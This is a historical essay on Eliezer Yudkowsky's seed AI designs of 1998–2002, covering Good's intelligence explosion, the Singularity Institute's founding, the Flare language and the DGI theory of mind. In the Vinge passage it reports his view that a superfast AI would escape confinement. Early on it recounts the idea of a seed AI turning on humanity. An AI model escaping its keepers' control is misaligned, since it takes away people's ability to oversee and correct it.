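# Seed AI: designs for a self-improving general intelligence, 1998 to 2001

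## What was a seed AI, and who wanted to build one in 1998?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that understands its own code, rewrites it to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to rewrite itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer with no academic post, says he invented the term, and between 1998 and 2002 he worked out a detailed design for such a machine. In those years a few researchers outside mainstream AI also published plans for machines with general intelligence, while most of the profession worked on much narrower problems.

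The definition dates from 24 November 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, answered a correspondent who had scoffed at the idea of a seed AI turning on humanity. He described an AI that can rewrite its source code and its whole architecture, and that repeats the redesign at each new level of intelligence. The loop would stop when the AI either reached the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, the building of molecular-scale machinery. He added that all this requires self-awareness, but only in the sense that the system has a model of itself, and he made no claim about conscious experience.

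Programmers write a program as source code, which is text in a language that people can read. A processor cannot run that text directly, so another program, called a compiler, translates it into numeric instructions that the processor can carry out. An ordinary program doesn't need its source code while it runs, but a seed AI would keep its own available, work out what each part does, edit it, and compile the new version.

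### From Good's machine to the seed

The reasoning behind the self-improvement loop is much older than the term "seed AI". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, identifies Alan Turing as a forerunner. In 1951, Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. The British statistician I. J. Good sketched the mechanism in 1959 and gave it its classic form in a 1965 paper.

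Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

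This argument depends much on its definition. A machine that beats everyone at everything also beats its own designers at design, so the first round of improvement follows almost directly from the definition. Later rounds require each new machine to find the next improvement without the search getting harder faster than the machines get smarter, and the argument gives no reason to expect this beyond the word "unquestionably".

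Good thought people would need to understand the brain better before they could build the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" rather than to be a program that could read itself. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another along connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right answers. Its skill is then stored as a large table of numbers, not as readable instructions written by a programmer. Good declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design their successors.

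Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea the name by which Yudkowsky's generation came to know it, the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk first given at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He chose the name because existing models of the future would stop working at that point, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw no way to prevent it, since any country that banned the research would only ensure that a rival got there first. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out, given years of its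 own time.

Vinge quoted Good at length, and both men were chiefly concerned with what happens after a machine passes the human level. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) called for an AI "initially dumber than human" that would redesign itself until it passed human ability. Good had treated self-improvement as a result of reaching the human level, while Yudkowsky made it the means of getting there. Programmers would then only have to build something that could grow into a mind of human quality.

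Good's machine is by definition a better designer than its makers, but a seed AI need not be. It does have to be good at improving AI programs while it is still poor at most other things, or self-improvement never starts. Yudkowsky thought this plausible because people are badly equipped for programming. He compared the human programmer to a blind painter, since people have no sense for code like the one they have for visual scenes, whereas a machine could have such a sense built in. Vinge had judged that improving people through networks and interfaces was probably a much easier route than pure AI, but Yudkowsky believed the reverse.

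The philosopher Max More, who belonged to the same circle, raised an early objection. He was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would immediately lead to drastically superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised in *Human AI to superhuman*, written in September 1998, and said that his attempt to answer it had turned into "Coding a Transhuman AI", the first draft of his design.

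### AI research around 1998

Few professional AI researchers would have recognised this as their subject. The AI that worked in the 1990s was narrow, meaning each program did one kind of task. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Waltz, a research vice president at the electronics company NEC, pointed to banking systems that detected credit-card fraud, telephone systems that understood speech, and industrial robots. The field had divided along similar lines. Doyle's 1996 survey of its directions split it into ten areas, and work on integrated models of human cognition was part of one.

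Two projects stood out to the public. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It searched enormous numbers of positions on special-purpose hardware and could only play chess. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had started in 1984, was meant to do much more. Its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, as statements in a formal language, hoping that a program with enough of it could reason about everyday matters. Yudkowsky rejected both approaches. In his *Plan* he complained that earlier schools of AI had usually relied on a few simple principles plus either a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge, whereas he expected a mind to need a tremendous amount of original design.

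AI researchers had reasons to make modest promises. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) takes a generation as about 30 years, which puts the deadline in 1997. Machine translation ran into trouble earlier. According to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article named after the field's periods of lost funding and confidence, researchers had underestimated how much a program must know about a sentence's subject to pick the right meaning of each word, and their slow progress had led to an official review by 1964. The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) still described AI as one of the most controversial areas of computer science, and reported that the controversy had affected both funding and research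 aims.

Mainstream AI still had an interest in general intelligence. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had started out in search of general problem-solvers and then shifted to specialised "performance programs". He thought it was beginning to turn again, towards programs with general, humanlike competence that would use the specialised ones as tools. A researcher in the 1990s could therefore want general AI and remain respectable, but would have risked that respectability by announcing a target date for superhuman intelligence.

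### The mailing lists and the Institute

The people who did announce such dates mostly talked by email. The Extropy Institute, a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, ran the Extropians list, whose members included Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In September 1998 members spent two weeks arguing about the Singularity, and Vinge took part. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains some of the exchange. Yudkowsky, who was 18, posted his draft during that debate.

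Yudkowsky admitted that his early estimates were loose. In November 1998 list member Eugene Leitl pressed him on his claim that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the price others had put on self-replicating machinery, about a billion dollars at the low end. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Technology evolves, ergo automation evolves* that the figure was pure intuition about how many programmers he would need and for how long. The following June another reader asked whether he had started building. Yudkowsky (1999) said in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he had been thinking about it a lot, but first had to make sure there would be an internet able to run the AI and a community of programmers able to write it.

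He also set up his own lists. The Singularitarians list opened in April 1999 to subscribers he had approved, and SL4 followed in February 2000. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how far an idea about future technology lies beyond what a listener already takes for granted. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes SL4 as a breakaway from the Extropians list and general AI as SL4's big topic. SL4 was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, contrasted it with a "free speech" list, saying that advanced topics usually took priority over going over the basics again.

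The movement met in person at the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky held its title of Senior Associate, and he hurried out *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) in time for its May gathering. In the *Plan* he named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he wanted a seed AI finished before anyone could fight a war using nanotechnology, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005. He stressed that these dates were deadlines, not predictions of when AI would arrive.

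The same document called for a non-profit to do the work, and on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to AI development. According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In September 2000, a member of the Extropians list asked whether the Institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (quoted in Atkins 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*).

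By then much of the *Plan* was out of date. Yudkowsky had believed that no single project would have the resources to build a mind, so he planned to recruit volunteers to write open-source code, which anyone could use and improve, and to start an industry selling AI tools to programmers. After the founding he decided that with a better theory of seed AI, a small private team might be enough, and he kept the idea of an industry as a fallback.

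### Three ideas to keep apart

A 2001 announcement in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* described seed AI as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Readers have often treated these abilities as the same thing as general intelligence, but separating the terms makes the period's other projects easier to follow.

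General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many domains. People have it, but they cannot edit their own neurons. Self-modification means that a program changes its own code or settings, which doesn't require much intelligence. A chess program that adjusts how much it values a bishop after each defeat is modifying itself. It may become a much stronger player, but skill at chess doesn't help with writing chess programs, so it gets no better at making the next adjustment. Recursive self-improvement requires a program to improve the abilities it uses to improve itself. Yudkowsky bet that a program with real understanding of its own code could start this process while its intelligence was still far from human, and reach full generality that way.

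Others were taking different approaches. Webmind Inc., founded in 1997 as Intelligenesis Corporation, was writing the Webmind AI Engine, a commercial program intended to have general intelligence. Hugo de Garis was using the CAM-Brain Machine, a computer with reconfigurable circuits, to evolve small neural networks that he planned to join into an artificial brain. Advocates of a "global brain" thought that people and computers, linked by the internet, might come to form one thinking system.

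De Garis's method, an evolutionary algorithm, produces many random variants of a design, scores each one on the task, discards the worst, and breeds the next batch from the best by mixing them and adding small random changes. The Foresight Institute's news pages reported that researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had used one kind of evolutionary algorithm, genetic algorithms, to design diesel engines that burned less fuel and polluted less. A seed AI is supposed to understand why a change to its code will help, whereas an evolutionary algorithm can find a better engine without any model of why it is better.

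The meaning of "seed AI" has since drifted. The LessWrong wiki, on a site that Yudkowsky founded, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites itself "without human intervention". His 1999 definition contained no such condition, and in 2001 the Institute wrote of "designing, developing, and teaching" its seed AI, so it evidently expected people to keep working on the program for some time.

### Timeline, 1997 to 2002

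Most dates for the Institute and its publications come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It puts the launch of the Singularitarians list in March 1999, but *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced the launch for 11 April.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Intelligenesis Corporation, later Webmind Inc., begins business; Deep Blue beats Kasparov in May |
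| September 1998 | The Extropians list debates the Singularity with Vinge; Yudkowsky posts a half-finished "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
| 11 April 1999 | The Singularitarians list opens |
| 24 November 1999 | Yudkowsky defines "seed AI" in a mailing-list post |
| 1 January 2000 | Yudkowsky publishes *The Plan to Singularity* |
| 6 February 2000 | The first message goes out on SL4 |
| 18 May 2000 | Yudkowsky releases version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" |
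| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel found the Singularity Institute |
| 8 April 2001 | The Institute announces its tax-exempt status and starts taking donations |
| 15 June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on designing an AI to be benevolent |
| 23 July 2001 | The Institute starts work on Flare, a programming language intended for AI |
| 7 April 2002 | Yudkowsky announces a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", the fullest statement of his theory |

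## How did the Singularity Institute's design develop from 1998 to 2002?

Yudkowsky wrote up the design four times in less than four years. "Coding a Transhuman AI" appeared half finished in September 1998, followed by version 2.0a in May 2000, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002. *The Plan to Singularity*, from January 2000, was about how to get the machine built. Over those years, self-improvement went from the main feature of the design to what he guessed was a tenth of the work, and the workforce he had in mind shrank from a worldwide software industry to one small team.

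### The 1998 draft and Max More's doubt

Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) was 210 kilobytes long, perhaps 30,000 words. He posted it on 7 September as a temporary version for the Extropians' debate with Vinge. One of its joke subtitles was "The Art of Seed AIs", so he was using the term more than a year before he defined it on the list. Much of the draft's content is clear from the section list in his announcement, posts in which he quoted or defended the draft, and a companion essay he announced an hour later.

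Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity Analysis* (1998) to answer Max More's doubt about the jump from human-level to superhuman AI. He argued that a program with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would also have a computer's speed. He imagined a Kasparov who wonders where he could put a queen, then blanks out for a fraction of a second while he checks a million moves. Such a program would also have a built-in sense for code, which human programmers lack. He therefore expected the hard part to come before that jump, when the AI had to understand its own architecture, meaning its parts and how they work together. Until then it could only tune the abilities it already had. After that it could design new ones, and he expected it to "go all the way". He called this a guess and attached "no great force" to it.

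Yudkowsky also made More's case better than More had. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a level at which any mind gets stuck. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are wired by a genetic process far less intelligent than the person it produces, so the human plateau isn't evidence about a mind that rewires itself. This is a fair answer, but it only removes a reason to expect a ceiling at the human level and gives no reason to expect that there isn't one. He granted that an AI short of computing power might stay at the human level for up to ten years.

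### Domdules

In the draft, Yudkowsky named his AI Elisson and designed it out of domain modules, or "domdules", each dealing with one kind of subject matter. In the *Plan*, he explained domdules through four abilities: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing (RNUI).

A domdule represents something with data structures that mirror that thing's elements. It notices things about what it represents by running many small routines, called codelets, which mark the data structures with simple facts, such as that two parts are similar or that one event came before another. The AI understands what a part is for by connecting those facts to its goals and to other domdules. It invents by starting from a goal and producing a design that meets it.

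A domdule for program code, for example, would hold the program as a structure of instructions and mark two passages as doing nearly the same thing. It would work out that both passages exist to keep a list in order. Given the goal of a shorter program, it would write one routine to replace them. Yudkowsky called a domdule for code a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The corresponding term in his later papers is "codic modality".

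Yudkowsky credited the idea to David Marr, who had modelled how vision gets from a flat image to solid objects through intermediate stages, each picking out more complex features than the one before. Marr called the middle of this process a "2½-D" description. In June 1999 a reader asked whether the AI would live in a simulated space with some objects to play with, or start straight away with full vision and natural language. Yudkowsky answered that an AI does need a sensory environment to anchor its thoughts, but already has a very rich one in code. He wanted to use Marr's work to get "2.5D code".

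By September 1999 the draft had grown to 343 kilobytes. That month Matt Gingell told Yudkowsky on the list that the design looked like classical AI, with modules full of specialised knowledge that communicate through a central model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that domdules hold codelets, not knowledge, and that their domains are things like causality and similarity, not cars or the French Revolution. He said there was no central store, and that "world-model" was his name for the contents of all the domdules and the connections between them.

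Gingell's other complaint was harder to deal with. He said that if you have written a program that can understand and improve itself in an open-ended way, you have already solved the interesting part of the problem. "Precisely," Yudkowsky answered, and he called this the entire problem of seed AI. A programmer in 1999 could have written data structures and codelets, but understanding and inventing needed explaining. Giving these abilities a place in the sequence doesn't explain how a program would acquire them.

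The draft also had a section on "self-swallowing compilers", an idea that is easier to follow in the *Plan*. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could compile source code into machine instructions and also turn machine instructions back into readable source code with comments. It could then read its own program in the computer's memory, understand it, improve it and compile the result. He credited Dan Clemmensen with the "self-optimizing compiler", which does the same job. He didn't think such a compiler would be enough to produce a Singularity. He expected it to produce a "superbly optimized design", perhaps with a few new tricks, but nothing with a wholly new purpose.

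### The Plan: from programming tools to seed AI

By the middle of 1999 Yudkowsky had put off building the AI and was designing a programming language. He thought a seed AI would need enormous computing power, and he worried that chip makers would keep supplying more only if ordinary customers had a reason to buy it. So he wanted "scalable software", which gets better, not just faster, with more computing power. Deep Blue was one of his examples, and he wanted word processors and accounting programs to work that way too.

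In the early hours of 28 April 1999 he had written in his notes that he might be able to "map out the full Path to the Singularity". He started with the final stage, Elisson, and worked backward to the new language, Flare, asking at each stage what would have to exist just before it. The result became the technical part of the *Plan*, which had two lines of software, Flare and an AI system called Aicore.

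| Stage in the *Plan* | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A cut-down version of the language, to attract volunteers |
| Aicore One ("Chrystalyn") | A simple AI whose domdules programmers write and connect by hand |
| Flare One | The full language, with AI help for people editing and debugging programs |
| Flare Two | AI inside the language itself; software libraries become domdules |
| Aicore Two and the Planetary AI Pool | A shared store through which AIs around the world exchange useful routines |
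| Self-optimizing compiler | AI that translates any program to and from Flare, including its own |
| Aicore Three | Domdules that learn how to connect to one another; an AI that can improve much of its own code |
| Elisson | The seed AI of the 1998 draft |

Businesses were supposed to pay for most of this without caring about the last row. Yudkowsky wrote that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper to write would sell. A company might write a domdule for cash-flow analysis and plug it into Aicore. An AI that had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere could soon look for them in the company's cash flow. Each sale would bring in more programmers. The most useful early domdules would be about code, so each improvement would also bring the AI closer to understanding itself.

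He called Chrystalyn a "crystalline" AI because its programmers would give every function and label a fixed meaning. The later stages would "decrystallize" it, as learned connections replaced the ones people had put in by hand.

Flare mattered to this because it was what he called "annotative". The Singularity Institute (2001) gave the example of a program that represents a person named Bob as an object with hands and legs. Another part of the program, which deals with society, can attach a social status of 19 to Bob. It stores this note in a separate compartment so that the note doesn't interfere with the code that first defined Bob. A programmer can then attach a further note to the number 19, or to the first note. In Python, a popular language that the Institute used for comparison, attaching a new property to an object is easy, but attaching anything to a plain number is awkward. Flare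 could attach notes to numbers because it stored everything as XML, a text format made of labelled elements that can contain other elements.

Flare suited codelets well because they work by attaching facts to data structures. It stored programs in the same format as data, so a codelet could attach facts to a piece of the AI's own code just as easily.

Volunteers were to write both lines as open-source code. Yudkowsky feared that somebody would patent an algorithm that every mind needs and hold up the work for twenty years, so he proposed a licence requiring anyone who built on Aicore to let open-source projects use the resulting patents. He also dropped his earlier idea of running the final program across the internet on many people's machines, because that would have given regulators and protesters an obvious target. He now planned to rent a supercomputer quietly.

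Although developing Elisson required Aicore and did not at first require Flare, he wanted to put the first resources into Flare. It was easier to build and much easier to explain, and the Institute would need an early success to grow. He hoped for a public release of Flare Zero within six months to a year of handing the project over, and did not expect Aicore to have a substantial user base for four years. He called all such figures "wild guesses".

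In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky worried that the AIs in the Planetary AI Pool would find all the easy improvements in the first two days, after which nobody would have a reason to take part. He also doubted that even Aicore Three would have the "fundamental spark of creativity" that a Singularity needed. His team would have to add that spark in the Elisson project, which he described as the deepest research humanity would ever face. The earlier work on compilers and business software was meant to supply money, tools and experienced programmers for this hardest problem, which was left until last.

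### Version 2.0a and the smaller team

Yudkowsky later added a note to the *Plan* that called for a small private team instead of the AI industry. He referred readers to the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" for the improved theory behind this change. The note also divided the building of the seed AI into three stages.

Yudkowsky published *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* in May 2000 and wrote of it, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." It was 180 kilobytes, about half the length the old draft had reached, but he described the finished sections as complete in themselves. In a notice for the Foresight Institute, he said that it covered how to build a general intelligence, "along with the specific issues" of an AI that modifies itself. Self-modification, which had been central to the 1998 draft, was now secondary to general intelligence.

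The codic cortex had also changed. Six days after the release, in *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky insisted that the analogy with the visual cortex was exact. The codic cortex notices simple features of code, then more complex ones built from them, and it can also picture a complex feature in terms of simple ones. A few months earlier, in the *Plan*, the domdule for code had been responsible for all of RNUI, including inventing a design to meet a goal. Now it only perceived and visualised, and the purposeful thinking had to happen elsewhere.

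Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his note on the *Plan* why the new theory would need fewer people, but this division suggests a reason. The old scheme relied on an industry to write domdules for hundreds or thousands of subjects. If an AI can form its own concepts from what it perceives, a small team might only have to build the machinery for forming them. Yudkowsky had not tested whether that machinery would work, so the smaller team was a prediction from theory.

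### The 2001 build order

The theory's next version was "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI. *Milestones for GISAI* (August 2001) set out the order in which Yudkowsky expected to build it. The parts would first have to work separately, then together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and debug the system until it produced that thought using general machinery, without special code to fake the result.

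From there the work would proceed along three tracks. One was for symbols, which correspond to concepts in the 2002 paper. The programmers would write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then work up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and then to "number". Next they would delete the symbol for three billiard balls and put the AI in a small simulated world where that symbol was obviously useful, to see whether the AI would form it again by itself. He thought it would be extremely difficult to get the AI to form "number" without help.

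Thoughts would begin as fixed patterns with blanks for symbols, and would gradually become as free as grammatical sentences. On the third track, deliberation, the AI would learn to think in sequence, with each thought changing the mental picture that set off the next. Yudkowsky guessed, in what he called the optimistic version, that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it could string together thoughts made from ready-made patterns and had some hand-written symbols for small numbers of things.

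The AI would modify itself throughout the process. In the first stage it would improve its own rules of thumb without understanding much, as Eurisko, an earlier program by Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat, had done. In the second it would use its growing general intelligence to understand its own design, and would rewrite itself from Flare into machine code. The self-swallowing compiler of 1998 was now a single step in the plan. The remaining stage would be mostly teaching, until the AI's skills reached human level and it went on to a Singularity.

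This is much more concrete than the *Plan*, since a programmer could check whether each milestone had been met. But Yudkowsky said he had left out memory, the sensory modalities, and "quite a few things" that had to happen before even the first milestone. The new theory was founded on perception, and tic-tac-toe was at a much higher level.

### What the Institute coded

When he wrote the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design. He accused himself of "aggravated vaporware" (vaporware is software that is announced but never delivered). Chrystalyn was "simply an idea".

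KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch of the Flare project in July 2001, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. The project listed a team of five. Yudkowsky had wanted to hand the language over so that he wouldn't hold it up, but he was listed as responsible for specifications and architecture. The project had also dropped the staged releases described in the *Plan*. Its feature list used new numbered levels, with a warning that they were unrelated to the old Flare Zero, One and Two.

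In its overview of the Flare project, the Singularity Institute (2001) said the Flare team was still working on the design and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The Institute had not yet begun coding the AI either. It thought Flare would probably not be ready when that coding began, in which case it would write the prototype in Python and switch to Flare later. Yudkowsky had meanwhile made the AI project less dependent on Flare. In his August milestones he called Flare necessary, but only as a more powerful tool, and said that the AI "doesn't take its shape from Flare".

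It's unclear whether the team ever had a working program that could run Flare code. An unsigned comment on the Tcl wiki, a site for users of another programming language, says Flare "never got any love from anyone, and then it died". The comment is poor evidence about the cause, but it is consistent with how little trace the language has left. The *Plan* had called for a skeleton version of the AI, named SimpleMind, as an early step, but there is no sign that anyone built it.

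### The 2002 paper

In February 2002 Yudkowsky wrote in a reply to another list member that building a seed AI would be about 80 per cent building general intelligence, 10 per cent making it self-improving and 10 per cent making it Friendly, his term for an AI that stays benevolent. These figures were another guess, but they show how far his attention had moved since "The Art of Seed AIs".

The paper he announced that April has the same proportions. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) begins with the foundations of the subject, which he ties to the work of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Most of the paper describes a mind as five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Self-improvement comes in the last part, among the advantages an AI could have over people. The title no longer includes the word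 "coding", and modalities and concepts replace domdules.

Yudkowsky wrote it as a chapter for a book that Ben Goertzel, a founder of Webmind, was editing with Cassio Pennachin under the title *Real AI*. The book came out five years later as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The chapter, Yudkowsky (2007), fills 113 of its pages.

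## How was the mind in the 2002 design supposed to work?

In "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a mind thinks by building and changing mental images. Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, where he called it the Institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence. The theory is called deliberative general intelligence (DGI), after deliberation, which people notice in themselves as an inner voice working through a problem. The theory has five levels, and each depends on the one below.

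| Level | What it consists of | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Data structures and routines; in people, nerve cells | Programmers write it |
| Sensory modalities | Systems that perceive a scene and can also imagine one | Programmers write them |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns in long-term memory, such as "red" or "five" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | Combinations of concepts that change a mental image | The AI invents each one for the occasion |
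| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | Thoughts prompt further thoughts |

### The triangular light bulb

Yudkowsky asks his readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb, without reasoning about it. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges, but others might see sharp edges or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He uses the exercise to introduce his terms and says it isn't evidence for the theory, because introspection is unreliable and the process takes less than a second.

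The mind first has to work out which aspect of "triangular" applies to the bulb. A pictured triangle has a colour and a line width as well as a shape, but only the shape is relevant here. Yudkowsky didn't notice himself making this choice, and he guessed that past use of the word had already marked shape as the part that matters. A concept with separable aspects like these is "faceted".

The shape then clashes with the bulb, because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. He briefly noticed the clash but didn't notice how his mind resolved it, and the triangle seemed to turn into a pyramid instantly. Perhaps his mind had tried several shapes associated with "triangle" at the same time and kept the one that fit best, though he couldn't rule out a more inventive process.

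That left him with a glass pyramid, whose sharp edges could cut someone. Nothing about "triangular" involves glass, so the knowledge that the pyramid was glass must have come from "light bulb" and stayed attached to the picture. He thinks his alarm at the sharp edges needed no reasoning, because the perceptual system that spots sharp glass in real life also reacts to imagined glass. The edges then became rounded and the picture settled. For this, his mind needed something like a knob that turns sharp edges into round ones, an idea he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He was more interested in how the mind makes the knob than in how it chooses which knob to turn.

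DGI explains this with two mechanisms in each sensory modality, feature detectors and feature controllers. The first layer of detectors picks out simple features such as edges, and later layers combine them into surfaces and objects. Controllers work in the opposite direction, so a command for "pyramid" sets the surfaces, which set the edges. A concept uses the detectors to test whether a picture fits it, and the controllers to change a picture until it does.

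Yudkowsky called the process on the way down "holonic conflict resolution." He borrowed "holonic" from the writer Arthur Koestler, who used it for things that are both wholes and parts. A surface, for example, consists of edges and is part of an object. At each layer the mind checks for conflicts, fixes them there if it can, and otherwise passes them back to the layer above. It can settle the conflict between flat and solid while choosing an overall shape, before it draws any edges, but it can notice the danger of sharp glass only once there are edges. The process stops when the picture is good enough. It had to be quick, because Yudkowsky assumed that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, which allows fewer than 200 steps in a row before the bulb appears.

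There was some evidence for controllers. Vivid mental images can leave after-images, though weaker ones than real sights leave. In cats, about a million nerve fibres run from a relay station in the brain to the visual cortex, and about ten million run back. There was no agreed explanation for the return fibres, which could carry the controllers' commands. Yudkowsky admitted that neuroscience allowed for feature controllers without establishing that they exist, while DGI requires them.

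Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa, answered Yudkowsky's announcement within a day. He pointed to papers linking the return fibres to the control of image contrast. This weakens the anatomical argument but doesn't refute it, since the same fibres could serve both functions. Houston also said that some neurons fire up to 1,000 times a second. That would allow five times as many steps, which is still very few compared with a computer.

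The larger gap is in the method, holonic conflict resolution, which Yudkowsky called a "structural framework" for proposing specific ways to find and fix conflicts. It specifies at what point a flat triangle should become a pyramid, but not how to write the routine that would come up with the pyramid.

### The arithmetic expert system

Many earlier AI programs stored knowledge in a semantic network, a web of labels joined by labelled links. "Light bulb" might have a link to "glass" and another to "fragile". The label has no parts, so it contains nothing that could be reshaped into a pyramid-shaped bulb. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to build the level of labels without the levels beneath it, and he used addition as an example.

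A computer's processor can add two 32-bit numbers, meaning numbers written as 32 binary digits, by working through them column by column. Each column has two digits and a carry, and each of these is 0 or 1, so a rule with eight cases is enough for the whole sum. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who know nothing of this. They try to build an expert system for arithmetic by entering facts one at a time: two and two make four, twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. Each number can take 2^32 values, so the number of pairs is

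2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19.

The researchers would need nearly 600 years to fill the table at a billion entries a second. In Yudkowsky's satire, they start internet projects to collect all the detailed knowledge that addition requires. Philosophers discuss how the label "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and hopeful futurists blame earlier failures on slow computers.

He thought that much of AI's trouble with common sense came from the same mistake. For example, anyone who has travelled from A to B and from B to C has travelled from A to C, and if X overtakes Y on a direct road to B, X is then nearer to B than Y is. A programmer could write down such facts forever. A mind with a visual modality doesn't need to store them, because it can picture the road and see who is nearer or where someone has been.

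Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy was partly unfair. Even if an arithmetic expert system would fail in this way, that doesn't prove that AI's real difficulties have the same cause. The comparison also makes semantic networks look better than they are. A Martian who read the table of sums without any explanation could work out from its regularities that it was about addition. But if someone replaced every label in a semantic network with a random name, he argued, nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

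This last claim seems too strong for a very large network, where the pattern of links alone would rule out many interpretations. The general point still holds, but it only identifies the problem and doesn't solve it. The analogy is persuasive because everyone already knows the eight-case rule that replaces the table. For common sense, the equivalent of that rule would be a working account of modalities and concepts, which the rest of the theory has to supply.

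### Code and sensory modalities

The code level is supposed to hold the AI's built-in machinery and as little else as possible. Yudkowsky thought good programmers were especially likely to put too much in code, because they are trained to work out how to solve a problem and then write down the solution. This gives the machine the result of their thinking but not the ability to think. He considered "knowing what not to program" an AI developer's most important skill.

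The code level needs suitable hardware below it, and computers differ from brains in awkward ways. A brain has about a hundred trillion slow connections between nerve cells, while a computer has few processors, which are fast. To recall a relevant memory, a brain might compare the current scene with every stored memory at once, which would take too much computation for a cluster of computers. Yudkowsky suggested "fuzzy hashing" instead. An ordinary hash function turns a piece of data into an address for storing it, and a small change in the data normally produces an unrelated address. A fuzzy hash would send similar memories to the same address, so the AI could find them together. The AI might miss connections that are obvious to people, and would then have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

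Ordinary programs are also fragile. Flipping one random bit in a running program may well crash it, while a small disturbance in a network of nerve cells usually does little harm. A learning system needs that tolerance because learning proceeds by small changes. Yudkowsky expected that programmers would have to add it deliberately, but he didn't say how, and he gave no algorithm for fuzzy hashing. He estimated that just listing all the code-level issues would take at least a third of a "complete constructive account" of a general AI.

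A sensory modality perceives data structures supplied by the code level. Yudkowsky advised against starting with human-style vision, which has to infer solid objects from the light that reaches the eye. He preferred small simulated worlds whose data the AI could read directly. If the same programmers blurred the picture and then wrote software to sharpen it, he expected the two efforts to cancel out. He proposed modalities for billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, and program code (the codic modality), in order of difficulty.

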